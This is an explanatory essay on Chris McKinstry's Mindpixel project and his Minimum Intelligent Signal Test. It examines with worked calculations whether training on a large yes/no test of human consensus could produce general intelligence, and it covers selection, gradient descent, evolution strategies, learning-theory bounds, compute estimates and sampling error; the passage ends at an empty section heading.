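# Can a large test of human knowledge train a machine toward general intelligence?

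## What is a fitness test of human knowledge, and who proposed training on one?

In July 2000 Chris McKinstry, a Canadian programmer who worked as a telescope operator in Chile, proposed a way to produce a human-like machine without first working out how a mind works. In *Chris McKinstry Replies*, an interview on the technology news site Slashdot, he said he intended to build "the world's most rigorous fitness test", a huge collection of yes/no statements with the answers ordinary people give to them. He would give the test to researchers rather than write the algorithm for consciousness himself, and their systems would "learn or evolve into consciousness" as they were repeatedly scored against it.

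Volunteers on the internet would supply the statements. Advertising shown to the volunteers would pay for research grants, and those who contributed more data would get a larger vote on how to spend the money. McKinstry said he would call the project a complete success when the cover of the journal *Science* announced that a machine had passed his yes/no version of the Turing test.

McKinstry spoke of consciousness where most researchers would have said intelligence, and he saw little difference between the two. In *Re: GAC*, McKinstry (2001) wrote that anyone who denied consciousness to a machine that really passed the Turing test was applying a double standard. His proposal can be judged without settling that question, because it rests on the narrower claim that a machine trained to score well on a large enough test of what people know will end up with the abilities people use to answer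 it.

### The basic terms

A *fitness function* is a rule that scores each candidate system, and the score is used to decide whether the candidate is kept, discarded or changed. A pigeon breeder who times her birds on the flight home and breeds from the fastest is using flight time as a fitness function. When the score is the total on a set of questions, the set is a *fitness test*, and each question with its accepted answer is an *item*.

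Researchers can use such a number to train a machine in two main ways. In evolution by selection, a researcher might start with a thousand programs that answer the items roughly at random, score them all, delete the lower half and copy the upper half with small random changes. A few of the copies will do slightly better than their parents, and the researcher repeats the cycle for many generations. Learning by adjustment needs only one system, typically a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical settings called weights. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.4 that water is wet. The accepted answer is yes, so the training procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that raises this probability, then moves on to the next item. In both methods, the quantity that the procedure is meant to raise is called its *training target*.

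A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. For example, two chess programs could be compared by giving them the same five hundred puzzles with known solutions. The puzzles become a fitness test when someone trains a program to score well on them. McKinstry wanted to use his collection as both a benchmark and a fitness test.

*Held-out items* are questions that the trainer keeps out of training and uses only to test the system. If a teacher drills a class on ninety sums and saves ten others for the exam, a pupil who has merely memorised the ninety answers will do badly on those ten. *General intelligence* here means the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A chess program that cannot learn draughts lacks it, however well it plays chess.

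### From the Turing test to one-bit answers

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a human judge holds a typed conversation with a hidden partner. A machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from a person. From 1991 the Loebner Prize offered $100,000 to the first program to pass an unrestricted version, and McKinstry wrote a chatbot named Jackie for the 1995 contest. Jackie searched a database for a stored reply to whatever the user had typed. If it found no exact match, it tried matching the input by sound or with the words in alphabetical order.

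Then the prize's founder, Hugh Loebner, changed the rules to require sound and video, and McKinstry withdrew in protest. He argued that blind and deaf people would fail such a test, so intelligence could not depend on how much information the channel carried. A person locked in a box could still prove they were human by answering yes/no questions, one bit at a time. In the interview that timothy published, McKinstry said this gave him the format for a database of human knowledge, and that he saw within minutes that it could train a neural network. He emailed Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, to ask whether he was missing something obvious. He said Minsky replied that it was possible but that the training corpus "would have to be enormous".

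His other complaint about the Turing test was that it gives only a pass or a fail. Łupkowski and Jurowska (2019), in *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test (MIST)*, quote his argument that such a test can identify an intelligent machine only after somebody has built one, while the people trying to build it need a test that can detect the first small signs of intelligence and runs without human judges. They add that Turing's own idea was less crude, since he expected each jury to judge quite a number of times, and the share of wrong verdicts is a graded score.

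The complaint about speed is stronger, because a selection procedure requires a score for every candidate in every generation. A thousand candidates over a thousand generations would require a million conversations. At five minutes each, these would take a single judge more than nine years of nonstop work.

McKinstry (1997), in *Minimum Intelligent Signal Test*, offered a replacement, usually shortened to MIST. It has four steps:

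1. The experimenter collects a number of yes/no items that people can readily answer, about half with the answer yes and half with the answer no, and records what people say.
2. The system answers the items in random order, with a fresh shuffle on every retrial. Each item therefore has to make sense on its own.
3. A judge who does not know which system gave the answers marks each one as consistent or inconsistent with human intelligence. Since the human answers are already on file, a program can do this.
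4. The score is the percentage of human-like answers.

Because of the even split in the first step, a program gains nothing by always saying yes. Random guessing scores 50% on average, and McKinstry called a system intelligent if its score differed statistically from that. If its score did not differ statistically from an average person's, he considered it as intelligent as an average person.

How much knowledge it takes to beat a guesser depends on the length of the test. On *N* balanced items the guesser's score has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*N*. With 100 items that is five percentage points, so a score of 55% means very little. With 10,000 items it is half a point, and 52% already lies four standard deviations above chance. A very long test can thus detect a very faint trace of knowledge, which is what somebody who wants to breed from faint traces needs. It also makes "intelligent"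 a low bar. Read literally, McKinstry's wording admits a program that scores 10%, because 10% differs from chance as well. (This is less silly than it sounds. A program that is wrong nine times out of ten must have picked up something about the right answers.)

McKinstry had already proposed this kind of training in the 1997 paper. He wrote that, given a very large corpus of items and answers, self-organising systems might develop human-like intelligence "with no programmer intervention". He compared the process to a medical CAT scan, which combines measurements from many angles into an image of the object being scanned. Here the measurements would be people's answers, and the object would be human common sense.

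### Collecting the items

McKinstry first called for contributions on an internet newsgroup in July 1996, according to *Like Minds*, a *Wired* feature by Kushner (2008). An early web form that emailed him each entry brought in about 450,000 items, by his own count. He started again with Mindpixel, which opened on 6 July 2000 and ran until 2005. Contributors received 20 shares in McKinstry's company for every submission, but the company never found a commercial partner.

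A visitor to the site typed in a statement that people would agree on, such as the site's own example "Water is wet". The site then asked the visitor to rate ten earlier submissions for truth and value, according to Circa2000's *Teaching the Web to Think* (2001). Strictly, a *mindpixel* was a statement whose answer many people had confirmed in this way, though McKinstry also used the word for new submissions. The database and the system he hoped to build on it were both called *Generic Artificial Consciousness*, or GAC, pronounced "Jack". The items that Łupkowski and Jurowska took from the project included "Are most cats furry?", whether people generally need light to see, and whether the word "cell" can mean both a thing that holds a nucleus and a thing that holds a prisoner. The accepted answer to all three is yes. They also included "Does Santa Claus deliver gifts on Easter?", for which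 the accepted answer is no.

Each visitor could answer only yes or no, but the database stored a number between −1 and 1 for each item. In *Re: GAC*, McKinstry (2001) told a critic of the yes/no format that this number was based on the probability that a person would answer yes. He gave no formula, but the simplest one that fits is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the *yes-rate*, the share of people who answer yes. If 19 out of 20 people agree that most cats are furry, *p* is 0.95 and the stored value is 0.9. An item that splits people evenly gets 0. A machine could then earn credit for being as unsure as people are, as well as for being right.

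Other projects were gathering common-sense knowledge at the time. Doug Lenat's Cyc had employed trained staff since 1984 to write facts and rules in a special programming language, and McKinstry estimated the cost at about $50 a rule. Open Mind Common Sense, which Push Singh and David Stork launched in September 2000, took plain sentences from the public, as Mindpixel did. McKinstry claimed that Mindpixel was different because it measured people's answers. He required at least 20 people to answer each item before he would treat it as established, and he dismissed the contents of the other two databases as hearsay.

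### How large it grew

The published counts appear to conflict. In May 2001, Circa2000 reported nearly 8 million ratings of more than 355,000 items. KurzweilAI's notice of 30 June, *'Artificial personality' to get psychological test* (2001), gave the same number of items and nearly 40,000 contributors. The next day, in *GAC*, McKinstry (2001) introduced himself to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technological progress, and described his database as a fitness test of more than 350,000 items. A lightly edited version of the message, dated 2 July, puts the number at more than 50,000. In both versions, he cites over 8 million measurements and says that at least 20 people had answered each item.

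The 350,000 figure may count everything submitted, and the 50,000 figure only validated items, which had reached 20 answers. Or 50,000 may be a typo for 350,000. A typo is slightly more likely, because 8 million answers spread over 350,000 items average about 23 each, so most items could have reached 20 by then. But the answers may not have been spread evenly, and McKinstry replied to messages that quoted each figure without correcting either. It is safest to say that Mindpixel had about 350,000 submissions in mid-2001 and between 50,000 and 350,000 validated items.

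Posters in an August 2002 newsgroup thread celebrated the millionth mindpixel submitted, and Kushner puts the final total at roughly 1.5 million submissions. That was about 0.15% of the project website's goal, quoted by Angelica (2001) in *RE: Is GAC Friendly?*, of over a billion facts from two million people by 2010.

### The Mona Lisa

McKinstry used a painting to explain the purpose of these items to the Extropians. Someone trying to evolve a picture of the Mona Lisa from random blotches would ideally have a copy of the painting as the fitness test. They would compare each candidate with it pixel by pixel, keep the closest matches, vary them and compare again. The second-best test would be a random sample of the painting's pixels, and "the larger the sample, the better will be the evolved copy", as McKinstry put it. In this analogy, the painting is the mind of an average person, each pixel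 is an item, and the pixel's colour is the answer people give.

How much a larger sample helps depends on the picture and on the procedure that produces the candidates. Suppose a black-and-white picture has 10,000 pixels and the test samples 500 of them. A candidate that matches all 500 gets a perfect score, whatever its other 9,500 pixels are. Neighbouring pixels in a portrait tend to match, so a procedure that fills each gap from its surroundings will get most of the rest right. In a picture of random static, neighbouring pixels carry no information about each other, so a larger sample helps only with the pixels it includes.

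McKinstry knew that he needed a picture of human knowledge as a whole, and in *Re GAC* (2001) he wrote that random samples of it carry information about the parts nobody sampled. He pictured every item as a point in a high-dimensional space. A system could estimate the truth of a new statement by comparing it with all the points already in the database, and the estimate would improve as points were added, though he thought the mathematics would need millions of them. If he was right, the answer to "Are most cats furry?" would also help answer "Do most kittens have fur?", even if nobody had submitted the second question. In the same message he quoted the hope, stated on his website, that a network trained on GAC would become indistinguishable from a person on any yes/no question, whether or not the database contained it. Training a network and checking its answers on held-out items could have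 tested this prediction.

### The training that was planned

In the Slashdot interview McKinstry had recommended recurrent neural networks for the job, and by July 2001 he was experimenting with two kinds of network. A *simple recurrent network*, which Jeffrey Elman described in 1990, processes a sentence one word at a time, combining each new word with its own previous internal state. Its response to "wet" can therefore depend on whether it has just processed "water is". A *self-organising map*, which Teuvo Kohonen invented, arranges its inputs on a grid so that similar ones end up close together. McKinstry told the Extropians that he hoped to have a paper on self-organising maps in peer review soon.

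His more ambitious plan was to use genetic programming, a technique associated with John Koza that applies variation and selection to computer programs. McKinstry argued that, with enough data, a computer could generate and test millions of ways of organising knowledge, whereas Cyc paid specialists to write a single one by hand. In *Re: Millionth Mindpixel Created Today!*, McKinstry (2002) posted the abstract of a book chapter, "Mind as Space", that describes the plan. The items would serve as the fitness function, and evolution would search for a geometrical arrangement of concepts that could sort new propositions into true and false. The chapter was a reply to Robert French, who had argued that only a machine that had lived a human life could pass a rigorous Turing test.

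McKinstry imagined running the finished classifier on millions of random strings with the letter or word statistics of English. Nearly all would be garbage that it could not classify. Occasionally, it would confidently classify a string it had never seen before as true or false, and he proposed calling that string an artificial thought.

There is no sign that McKinstry completed any of this. The 2002 abstract offers "a possible method". That July he emailed Singh a paper on language models and commented that the approach "just needs to be trained" on validated propositions, so he had evidently not trained one. Singh had earlier called the idea of training a neural network on the Mindpixel database "clearly ridiculous". This time he replied more mildly that large datasets helped, but that statistical methods were still too weak to learn complex things and the right learning component was missing.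 Kushner, who reported both exchanges, found no trained system at the end of the project, only the enormous collection of questions. McKinstry died in January 2006, and "Mind as Space" appeared in print two years later. The idea went untested because there was no suitable system to train, so Mindpixel provides no evidence either way about whether training on such a test works.

### The objections of July 2001

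The Extropians objected before there were any results, mostly within three days and under the subject line *Re: GAC*. Yudkowsky (2001), a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that GAC was mainly useful for evolving another copy of GAC. He compared it to an image of the Mona Lisa, which cannot be used to evolve Leonardo da Vinci. Leitl (2001) objected that marking answers right or wrong gives a learning system no useful gradient, meaning no sign that it is getting closer to the right answer. Bradbury (2001) pointed out that nobody had vetted the contributors and that the consensus of average people is often wrong. Finlayson (2001) quoted Amara Angelica's view that single sentences open only "a limited window into the structure of the mind". Brian Atkins, the director of Yudkowsky's institute, doubted that anyone would have the computing power to evolve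 a population of such machines before 2030 (Atkins 2001). Two days later he granted that a network might learn to answer every item correctly, and perhaps new ones too, but said that the result would still be at most "some kind of advanced search engine" that understood nothing (Atkins 2001).

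## How would a test score shape a learning or evolving system?

In July 2001, Leitl doubted that marking answers right or wrong would show a learning system which way to improve, and Atkins doubted that anyone would have enough computing power. Arithmetic can settle a good part of both objections, but the answers depend on how the training procedure uses the score. Selection extracts far less information from the score than gradient descent, the usual form of learning by adjustment.

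### Selection

In the 1990s the British researcher Adrian Thompson applied the cycle of variation, scoring and selection to a chip that software can rewire, aiming for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* describes the slow progress. At generation 220 the chip did little more than copy its input. Around generation 650 it showed some sensitivity to the lower tone, and by generation 1,400 it was right more than half the time. After just over 4,000 generations it reliably output zero volts for one tone and five for the other. Thompson never specified how the circuit should separate the tones. He needed only variants that differed slightly in quality and a score fine enough to register the difference.

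A selection run on a million yes/no items would work the same way. Suppose a program answers 512,000 of them correctly, and a random change to its code corrects its answer about the fur of cats without changing any others. The total rises to 512,001, and the changed program outranks its parent. But the total does not show which item improved or which part of the code caused it, so the next change is as random as the last. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) makes the same criticism of training language models to write software by pass or fail. A single pass/fail bit shows that a program failed but not where or why, so it filters finished work without guiding the steps along the way.

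### Gradient descent

Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved a little. It then shifts all the weights at once, each in proportion to its effect on the error.

A network with two weights is enough to show the steps. Suppose the item "Water is wet" reaches it as two signals, 1.0 and 0.5, and the weights are −0.5 and 0.19. The network multiplies each signal by its weight and adds the results, which gives −0.405. A standard squashing function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns this sum into a probability of yes, here 0.40. The accepted answer is yes, or 1, so the output is 0.6 too low. Under the most common error measure (cross-entropy, defined below), the size of the slope for each weight is this shortfall times the weight's signal, so raising the first weight lowers the error at a rate of 0.6 and raising the second lowers it at a rate of 0.3. With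 a step size of 0.5, the weights become −0.2 and 0.34, and the output rises to 0.49. Further steps would take it past 0.5.

Real networks have many layers, so most weights affect the answer only through other weights. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the slopes, works backwards from the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to find every slope exactly. This takes roughly twice as much computing as producing the answer, whether the network has a hundred weights or a billion. Producing an answer and computing a separate correction for each of a billion weights therefore takes about as much computing as producing three answers.

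### Hard edges

Leitl was correct about gradient descent if the score counts only right and wrong answers. A network that puts the probability of yes at 0.40 for "Water is wet" scores zero, because 0.40 is below the 0.5 threshold for a yes. A slight change to a weight might raise the probability to 0.401, which also scores zero. The slope of the score is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the score jumps and has no slope, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights.

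McKinstry's reply, that GAC stored graded values, does not quite meet the objection. The stored values make the target graded, but the slope comes from letting the machine give graded answers. If the machine may only say yes or no, the error still jumps at the threshold and stays flat on both sides, even with a target of 0.9. If the machine may answer 0.40, even a target of 1 gives a usable slope, as in the two-weight example. McKinstry's 1997 rules for the MIST allowed only yes/no answers. He needed to relax this restriction for the machine during training, which is easy to do and removes Leitl's objection to gradient descent.

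Selection needs candidates with different scores, but it doesn't need a gradient. On a test with a million items, the total can rise in a million small steps. A sharp threshold is a problem only when no variant crosses it.

A method called evolution strategies shows how a population can climb a score made entirely of edges. The researcher makes *N* copies of a network and adds a different set of random noise, εₙ, to the weights of each. The copies take the test, and the researcher rescales their scores so that the average is zero. Each set of noise then counts for or against a change according to how its copy scored. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the update as

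θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + α · (1/*N*) · Σ r̂ₙ εₙ

where θ is the list of weights, r̂ₙ is the rescaled score of copy *n* and α is the step size. In plain words, the network moves towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly.

Suppose a weight is set to 0, and the network gets an item right only if that weight exceeds 0.5. The slope of the score at 0 is zero. But if the noise added to each copy's weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of the copies will get the item right, and the update will move the weight up towards theirs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average score of the copies changes smoothly as the weight they are centred on changes, even where the score itself jumps. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only about one copy in 3.5 million would exceed 0.5, so a population of a thousand would almost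 certainly learn nothing from that item.

The method works on large models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to seven language models with between half a billion and eight billion weights. The models had to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, they could make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers scored only complete responses and used a population of just 30, yet they raised one three-billion-weight model from 10.0% to 60.5% correct. The best of the standard reinforcement-learning methods, which also learn from scores on finished answers, reached 32.5% with the same number of scored examples. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the smoothing explains the advantage, but say direct evidence is still missing.

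Selection can also use any score, including one that depends on the answers to two questions at once. Such a score can reward a system whose stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies for this reason, since the usual procedure treats the two questions as separate inputs.

All of these models had already learned a great deal before anyone scored them. McKinstry's networks would have started from nothing, and training from scores has worked much less well in that case. *Pretraining*, the first stage in building a language model, starts from random weights and adjusts them on a large body of text. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) reports that slopes estimated from scores alone fail at this stage, although they are practical for adjusting a finished model.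 *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) says such methods are attractive because they use less memory. A model with 30 billion weights needs about 60 gigabytes, against 600 for backpropagation. But the paper also says that these methods have made slower progress.

Sarkar and colleagues did train a small language model from scratch this way. It reached 3.40 bits of error per byte of text, slightly better than the 3.58 of a comparison network that learned by plain gradient descent on batches of the same size. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison is loose. Training the first network took a population of 1,048,576 copies and about 180 times as many hours of processor time as training the second, and a population of two did far worse. Even here the score was graded, based on the probability the model gave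 the actual text.

Almost all of a random change to a network's million weights is irrelevant to any given improvement. If the score is smooth, a thousand random probes of such a network give an estimated direction whose cosine with the true slope is about 0.03, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. It is an open question why 30 probes are enough for a finished model with billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions matter by then.

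### Scoring against the yes-rate

Once the machine answers in probabilities, the trainer has to choose how to measure the distance between its answers and the human ones. Let *a* be the machine's answer to an item and *p*, as before, the item's yes-rate. The *squared error* is (*a* − *p*)², and the *cross-entropy* is −[*p* ln *a* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *a*)]. Both are summed over all items, and lower totals are better.

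Take three items with yes-rates of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.60, and two candidates that answer them as follows.

| Yes-rate | A answers | B answers | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.0900 |
| Total | | | 0.0150 | 0.3025 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both candidates answer yes, no, yes and get full marks. A breeder who counted right answers would have to choose between them at random. B's squared error is about twenty times A's, because B's outputs are near the threshold on the two items on which people nearly agree and near one end of the scale on the item that divides them. On McKinstry's scale from −1 to 1, all the squared errors are four times as large, but the ranking is the same.

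Cross-entropy is 1.255 for A and 2.067 for B. The minimum here is 1.197, not zero, because even a machine that gave every yes-rate exactly could not predict the next person's answer with certainty. A is therefore 0.058 above the minimum, and B is 0.870 above it.

The two measures differ most when a machine is confidently wrong. Suppose everyone answers yes to an item and the network outputs 0.01. Its squared error is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but the squashing function is so flat at that point that the slope with respect to the network's final sum is only about 0.02. The slope of the cross-entropy is 0.99, about fifty times steeper, so the network recovers much sooner. Cross-entropy also removes the need to compute yes-rates in advance. Its slope is *a* − *p*, so training on twenty individual answers one at a time gives the same slope, on average, as training on their yes-rate.

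### How much information the answers hold

A million yes/no answers hold at most a million bits, or 125 kB. If the questions always came in the same order, a string of that length would answer all of them perfectly. The MIST shuffles its items, so a table would also need an index from the wording of each question to its place in the string. Standard hashing techniques can do this in two or three bits per item, which brings the total to about 500 kB at most. For a question outside the collection, the table would return the stored answer to some unrelated item. This is the simplest form of Yudkowsky's objection, that a search that rewards only the score on these items would not favor anything cleverer than the table.

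The share of people who answer yes to each item carries more information. If twenty people answer each item, that share has 21 possible values and carries at most 4.4 bits, or about 550 kB for a million items. The wording of the items contains still more information, which a training target such as next-word prediction can also use.

The training method limits how fast a system can take in this information. Keeping the best of 1,000 candidates carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Because the variations are random, any information about the answers that the surviving line gains in that generation must come from this choice. If the million answers had no pattern, selection would need at least 100,000 generations to absorb them, with each of the 1,000 candidates answering a million questions in every generation. A method that uses the full ranking of the candidates can take in more, up to about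 8,500 bits a generation, which is one reason evolution strategies do better than copying the winner. Gradient descent uses every answer separately, so a single pass through the collection exposes one network to all million bits.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) counts bits in a similar way for language models. A pass/fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt. A worked solution contains many, but a good share of them are irrelevant to correctness. The paper argues that the reward's few bits are cleaner, which helps when training can change only a handful of parameters. Scoring is therefore a sensible way to adjust a capable model, but training one from scratch this way would be slow.

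### How many items guarantee success on new ones

The table fails on new questions because it is as large as the collection it stores. A much smaller program that still got every item right would have to use some pattern in the answers, and a standard result in learning theory gives how small the program must be for this to hold.

Call a program *bad* if it gives the wrong answer to more than a share *e* of all the items that people might submit. The chance that one particular bad program gets *N* randomly drawn items right is at most (1 − *e*)^*N*, which is less than exp(−*eN*). There are 2^*k* programs of *k* bits, so the chance that any bad one among them gets a perfect score is at most 2^*k* · exp(−*eN*). Require this to be no larger than *d* and solve for *N*:

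*N* ≥ (*k* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / *e*

With that many items, a program of *k* bits that answers all of them correctly has an error below *e* on new items, with probability at least 1 − *d*.

If *N* is one million and both *e* and *d* are 0.05, *k* is about 72,000 bits, or 9 kB. If someone found a program that small which got all million items right, they could be 95% confident that it would answer at least 95% of new ones correctly. The program would also compress the million answers to a fourteenth of their length. If such a program exists, the minimum number of generations selection needs falls from 100,000 to about 7,200, because selection has to transmit fewer bits.

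Mindpixel's own collection would have supported only a smaller program. The 350,000 submissions it had in mid-2001 allow about 3.2 kB, or 450 bytes if only 50,000 of them were validated. The formula also applies only to a program with a perfect score, which no real candidate would get. If the trainer instead allows an error rate on new items up to five percentage points higher than on the million old ones, a cruder bound applies and the limit drops to about 900 bytes.

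These figures apply only if the new items are drawn at random from the same source as the old ones. A perfect score on volunteers' one-line statements does not guarantee good performance in long conversations, or on statements that volunteers would never think of.

McKinstry justified relying on samples by comparing complex thought to a complex waveform, and yes/no items to the simple sine waves that add up to it. He said that "you even get to use the same math". Engineers can rebuild a waveform exactly from regular samples, but only if they know that it contains no frequencies above a certain limit. The limit on program length plays a similar role in the formula. In both cases, the sample determines the whole only if the whole is simple enough, and no amount of data can prove that in advance.

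The formula's guarantee covers the worst case. It holds whatever the pattern in the answers and whatever the training method, even if someone searches every program with a perfect score and picks the one that does worst on new items. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has a *k* of 32 million, so the guarantee would require about 440 million items. In practice, the network may need fewer, because gradient descent does not select programs that way. Many different settings of the weights produce the same answers, and training reaches some kinds of solution far more readily than others.

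A refined version of the bound accounts for this by replacing *k* with the length of the description of the program that training actually finds. The researcher fixes the code for these descriptions before seeing the data, and it gives some programs short descriptions and others long ones. If rounding off most of a trained network's weights leaves its answers unchanged, the network's description can be far shorter than 32 million bits. A large network can therefore generalise from a million items, even though it can also memorise a million coin tosses. The calculation doesn't show which of the two a given training run will produce, so researchers can find out only by testing the network on held-out items.

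### The cost of evolving a mind

Atkins saw no point in promoting the idea in 2001 if the computing power to evolve a whole population would not exist until 2030 or later. McKinstry answered that the problem was simpler than most people thought, because most of the brain's complexity goes into staying alive and in working order against the second law of thermodynamics. He said that networks much simpler than the brain could outperform it with the right training data. He also said that data had to come first, since machine translation and speech recognition had become interesting only once researchers had large collections of text and speech.

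Several people have since estimated how much computation it would take to repeat natural evolution. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, start from the world's 10¹⁹ insects. They give each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly and multiply by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a neuron takes from a few arithmetic operations a second to ten billion, depending on the detail. They conclude that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, though multiplying their own figures gives a lower end nearer 10³⁴. Over the year, the published range adds up to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

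Later estimates fall inside that range. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra multiplied about 10²⁵ operations a second for all nervous systems by the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first ones appeared, to get 10⁴¹ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, started from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They got an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ by converting it into computation at the efficiency of a human body, and 6 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of a human brain. These three figures are close together, but they all assume that one rerun of evolution would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this may be false. Every species that wonders about its origins lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weak evidence that it would evolve in a second attempt.

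Current models use far less computing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any model for which it has an estimate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cotra's 10⁴¹ is a hundred trillion times as much. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would reach 10⁴¹ in about twenty years. But the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and twenty more years of that would multiply it by some 76 billion, which no one could afford. On a fixed budget, with chips improving at their present pace, reaching 10⁴¹ would take about eighty years. Atkins was right about a literal rerun of evolution, but his date was much too early.

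McKinstry was not proposing a literal rerun of evolution, though, and Shulman and Bostrom list reasons why an engineer could manage with much less computation. Most natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as immunity to parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it often selects against intelligence, because large brains consume energy and take a long time to mature. An engineer could select for intelligence alone and provide a smooth series of harder and harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom don't know whether this would cut the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They add that scoring the candidates typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary program. McKinstry's test has an advantage here, because a system can answer a yes/no item without a simulated body or a simulated world.

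A rough calculation shows how much computation his plan would have needed. Assume a network with a million weights that needs 20 million operations to process one short sentence. At 10 bits a generation, selection would take 100,000 generations to absorb a million patternless answers. With 1,000 candidates in each generation, each answering a million items, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ operations. A personal computer of 2001, at about a billion operations a second, would have needed some 63,000 years. One modern AI chip could do it in a few weeks. These figures are a best case for selection, because 10 bits is the most a generation can gain and most generations would gain far less.

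Gradient descent on the same network and items takes much less computation. Training on an item takes three times as many operations as answering it, so a hundred passes through the collection take 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about ten weeks on the 2001 machine. Atkins conceded that a network could learn all the items.

McKinstry's reply has held up better than the plan it defended. Developers did build broadly capable systems with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used, and large collections of human data were essential to that. The reduction came from gradient descent and from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, and had little to do with his remark about thermodynamics. For the data Mindpixel actually collected, computing power was an obstacle only to evolving the machine. An ordinary computer of the time could have trained a small network on that data in weeks.

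## What would make the test a sound measure of what people know?

A network trained on Mindpixel's data would have learned the flaws in the data too. McKinstry had promised the most rigorous fitness test in the world, but even a small test has to meet several requirements to be rigorous. Suppose a town council wants to find out what its residents know about first aid and writes a quiz of forty yes/no questions.

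1. *A representative sample of people.* If the council hands out the quiz at a hospital open day, too many of the answers will come from nurses.
2. *A representative sample of knowledge.* If thirty of the questions are about burns, the council will learn little about what residents would do for someone who is choking.
3. *Reliable answers.* Whether to move an injured person depends on whether the car is on fire. If the question leaves that out, the same resident might answer yes on Monday and no on Friday.
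4. *Construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. If the questions are full of medical Latin, the quiz partly measures vocabulary.

### Whose beliefs the test records

Bradbury doubted that Mindpixel's contributors were a representative sample. He told McKinstry that Jesuit priests and neo-Nazis would produce very different tests, and that people with internet access were probably a little cleverer and richer than most. Even a good sample would yield only an average person's beliefs, true or false. He wrote that twenty people might confirm that God exists, but their agreement would not make it true.

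McKinstry replied the same day that, for the time being, he cared only about items on which nearly everyone agreed, not those on which Jesuits and neo-Nazis differed. He accepted that agreement does not make a belief true, but said he was measuring "our shared conception of reality" rather than reality itself. He added that he could later give contributors an objective test and have GAC give more weight to those who did well.

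His answer about truth is good if the aim is a human-like machine. Suppose that 80% of people wrongly believe an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China. A machine that answers yes is then a better model of people, even though its answer is false. Bradbury wanted an advanced AI and had little interest in what the average person knows, so the two men partly wanted different tests. Favouring the high scorers would have moved Mindpixel closer to Bradbury's, but it would no longer have measured the average person.

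The answer about sampling is weaker, because a consensus among contributors need not be a consensus among people in general. In one Mindpixel item, contributors judge whether PC stands for "personal computer". Nearly everyone on the web in 2000 would have said yes, but someone in Britain without a computer might have thought first of a police constable. Even twenty thousand contributors of the same kind would make the result more precise without correcting the skew.

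### What twenty answers can settle

McKinstry justified his rule of 20 people per item by citing the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent answers follows a bell curve around the true average. The theorem does not establish that 20 people are enough, because the number needed depends on how divided people are. If a share *p* of the population would answer yes and *n* people are asked at random, the standard error of the measured yes-rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

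| True yes-rate | Standard error with 20 people | People needed for a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.9 points | 119 |
| 80% | 8.9 points | 400 |
| 50% | 11.2 points | 625 |

Twenty people are enough to determine the accepted answer to a yes-or-no item when nearly everyone agrees. If 95% of the population would answer yes, the chance that most of the twenty answer no is less than one in a billion. But if only 55% would, most of the twenty will answer no about 25% of the time and they will split evenly another 16% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 55% from 50% takes nearly 400 people.

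An item that divides people can also look unanimous when only 20 people answer it. If four people in five would answer yes, all 20 will do so about 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 such items, more than a hundred would look unanimous.

McKinstry's restriction to consensus items was therefore about as much as his data could support, but it excluded the divided items, where the graded values he stored matter most. Twenty answers measure those items badly. On his scale from −1 to 1, the standard error for an evenly split item is about 0.22.

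The problem is smaller in training than in testing. Errors in separate yes-rates are random, so they partly cancel when a network learns from many similar items. For example, a network could learn roughly how people divide on questions about manners even if no single yes-rate on manners were accurate. For training, McKinstry might have done better with five answers each on four times as many items, provided he had another way to filter out nonsense.

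### Answers that no single person would give

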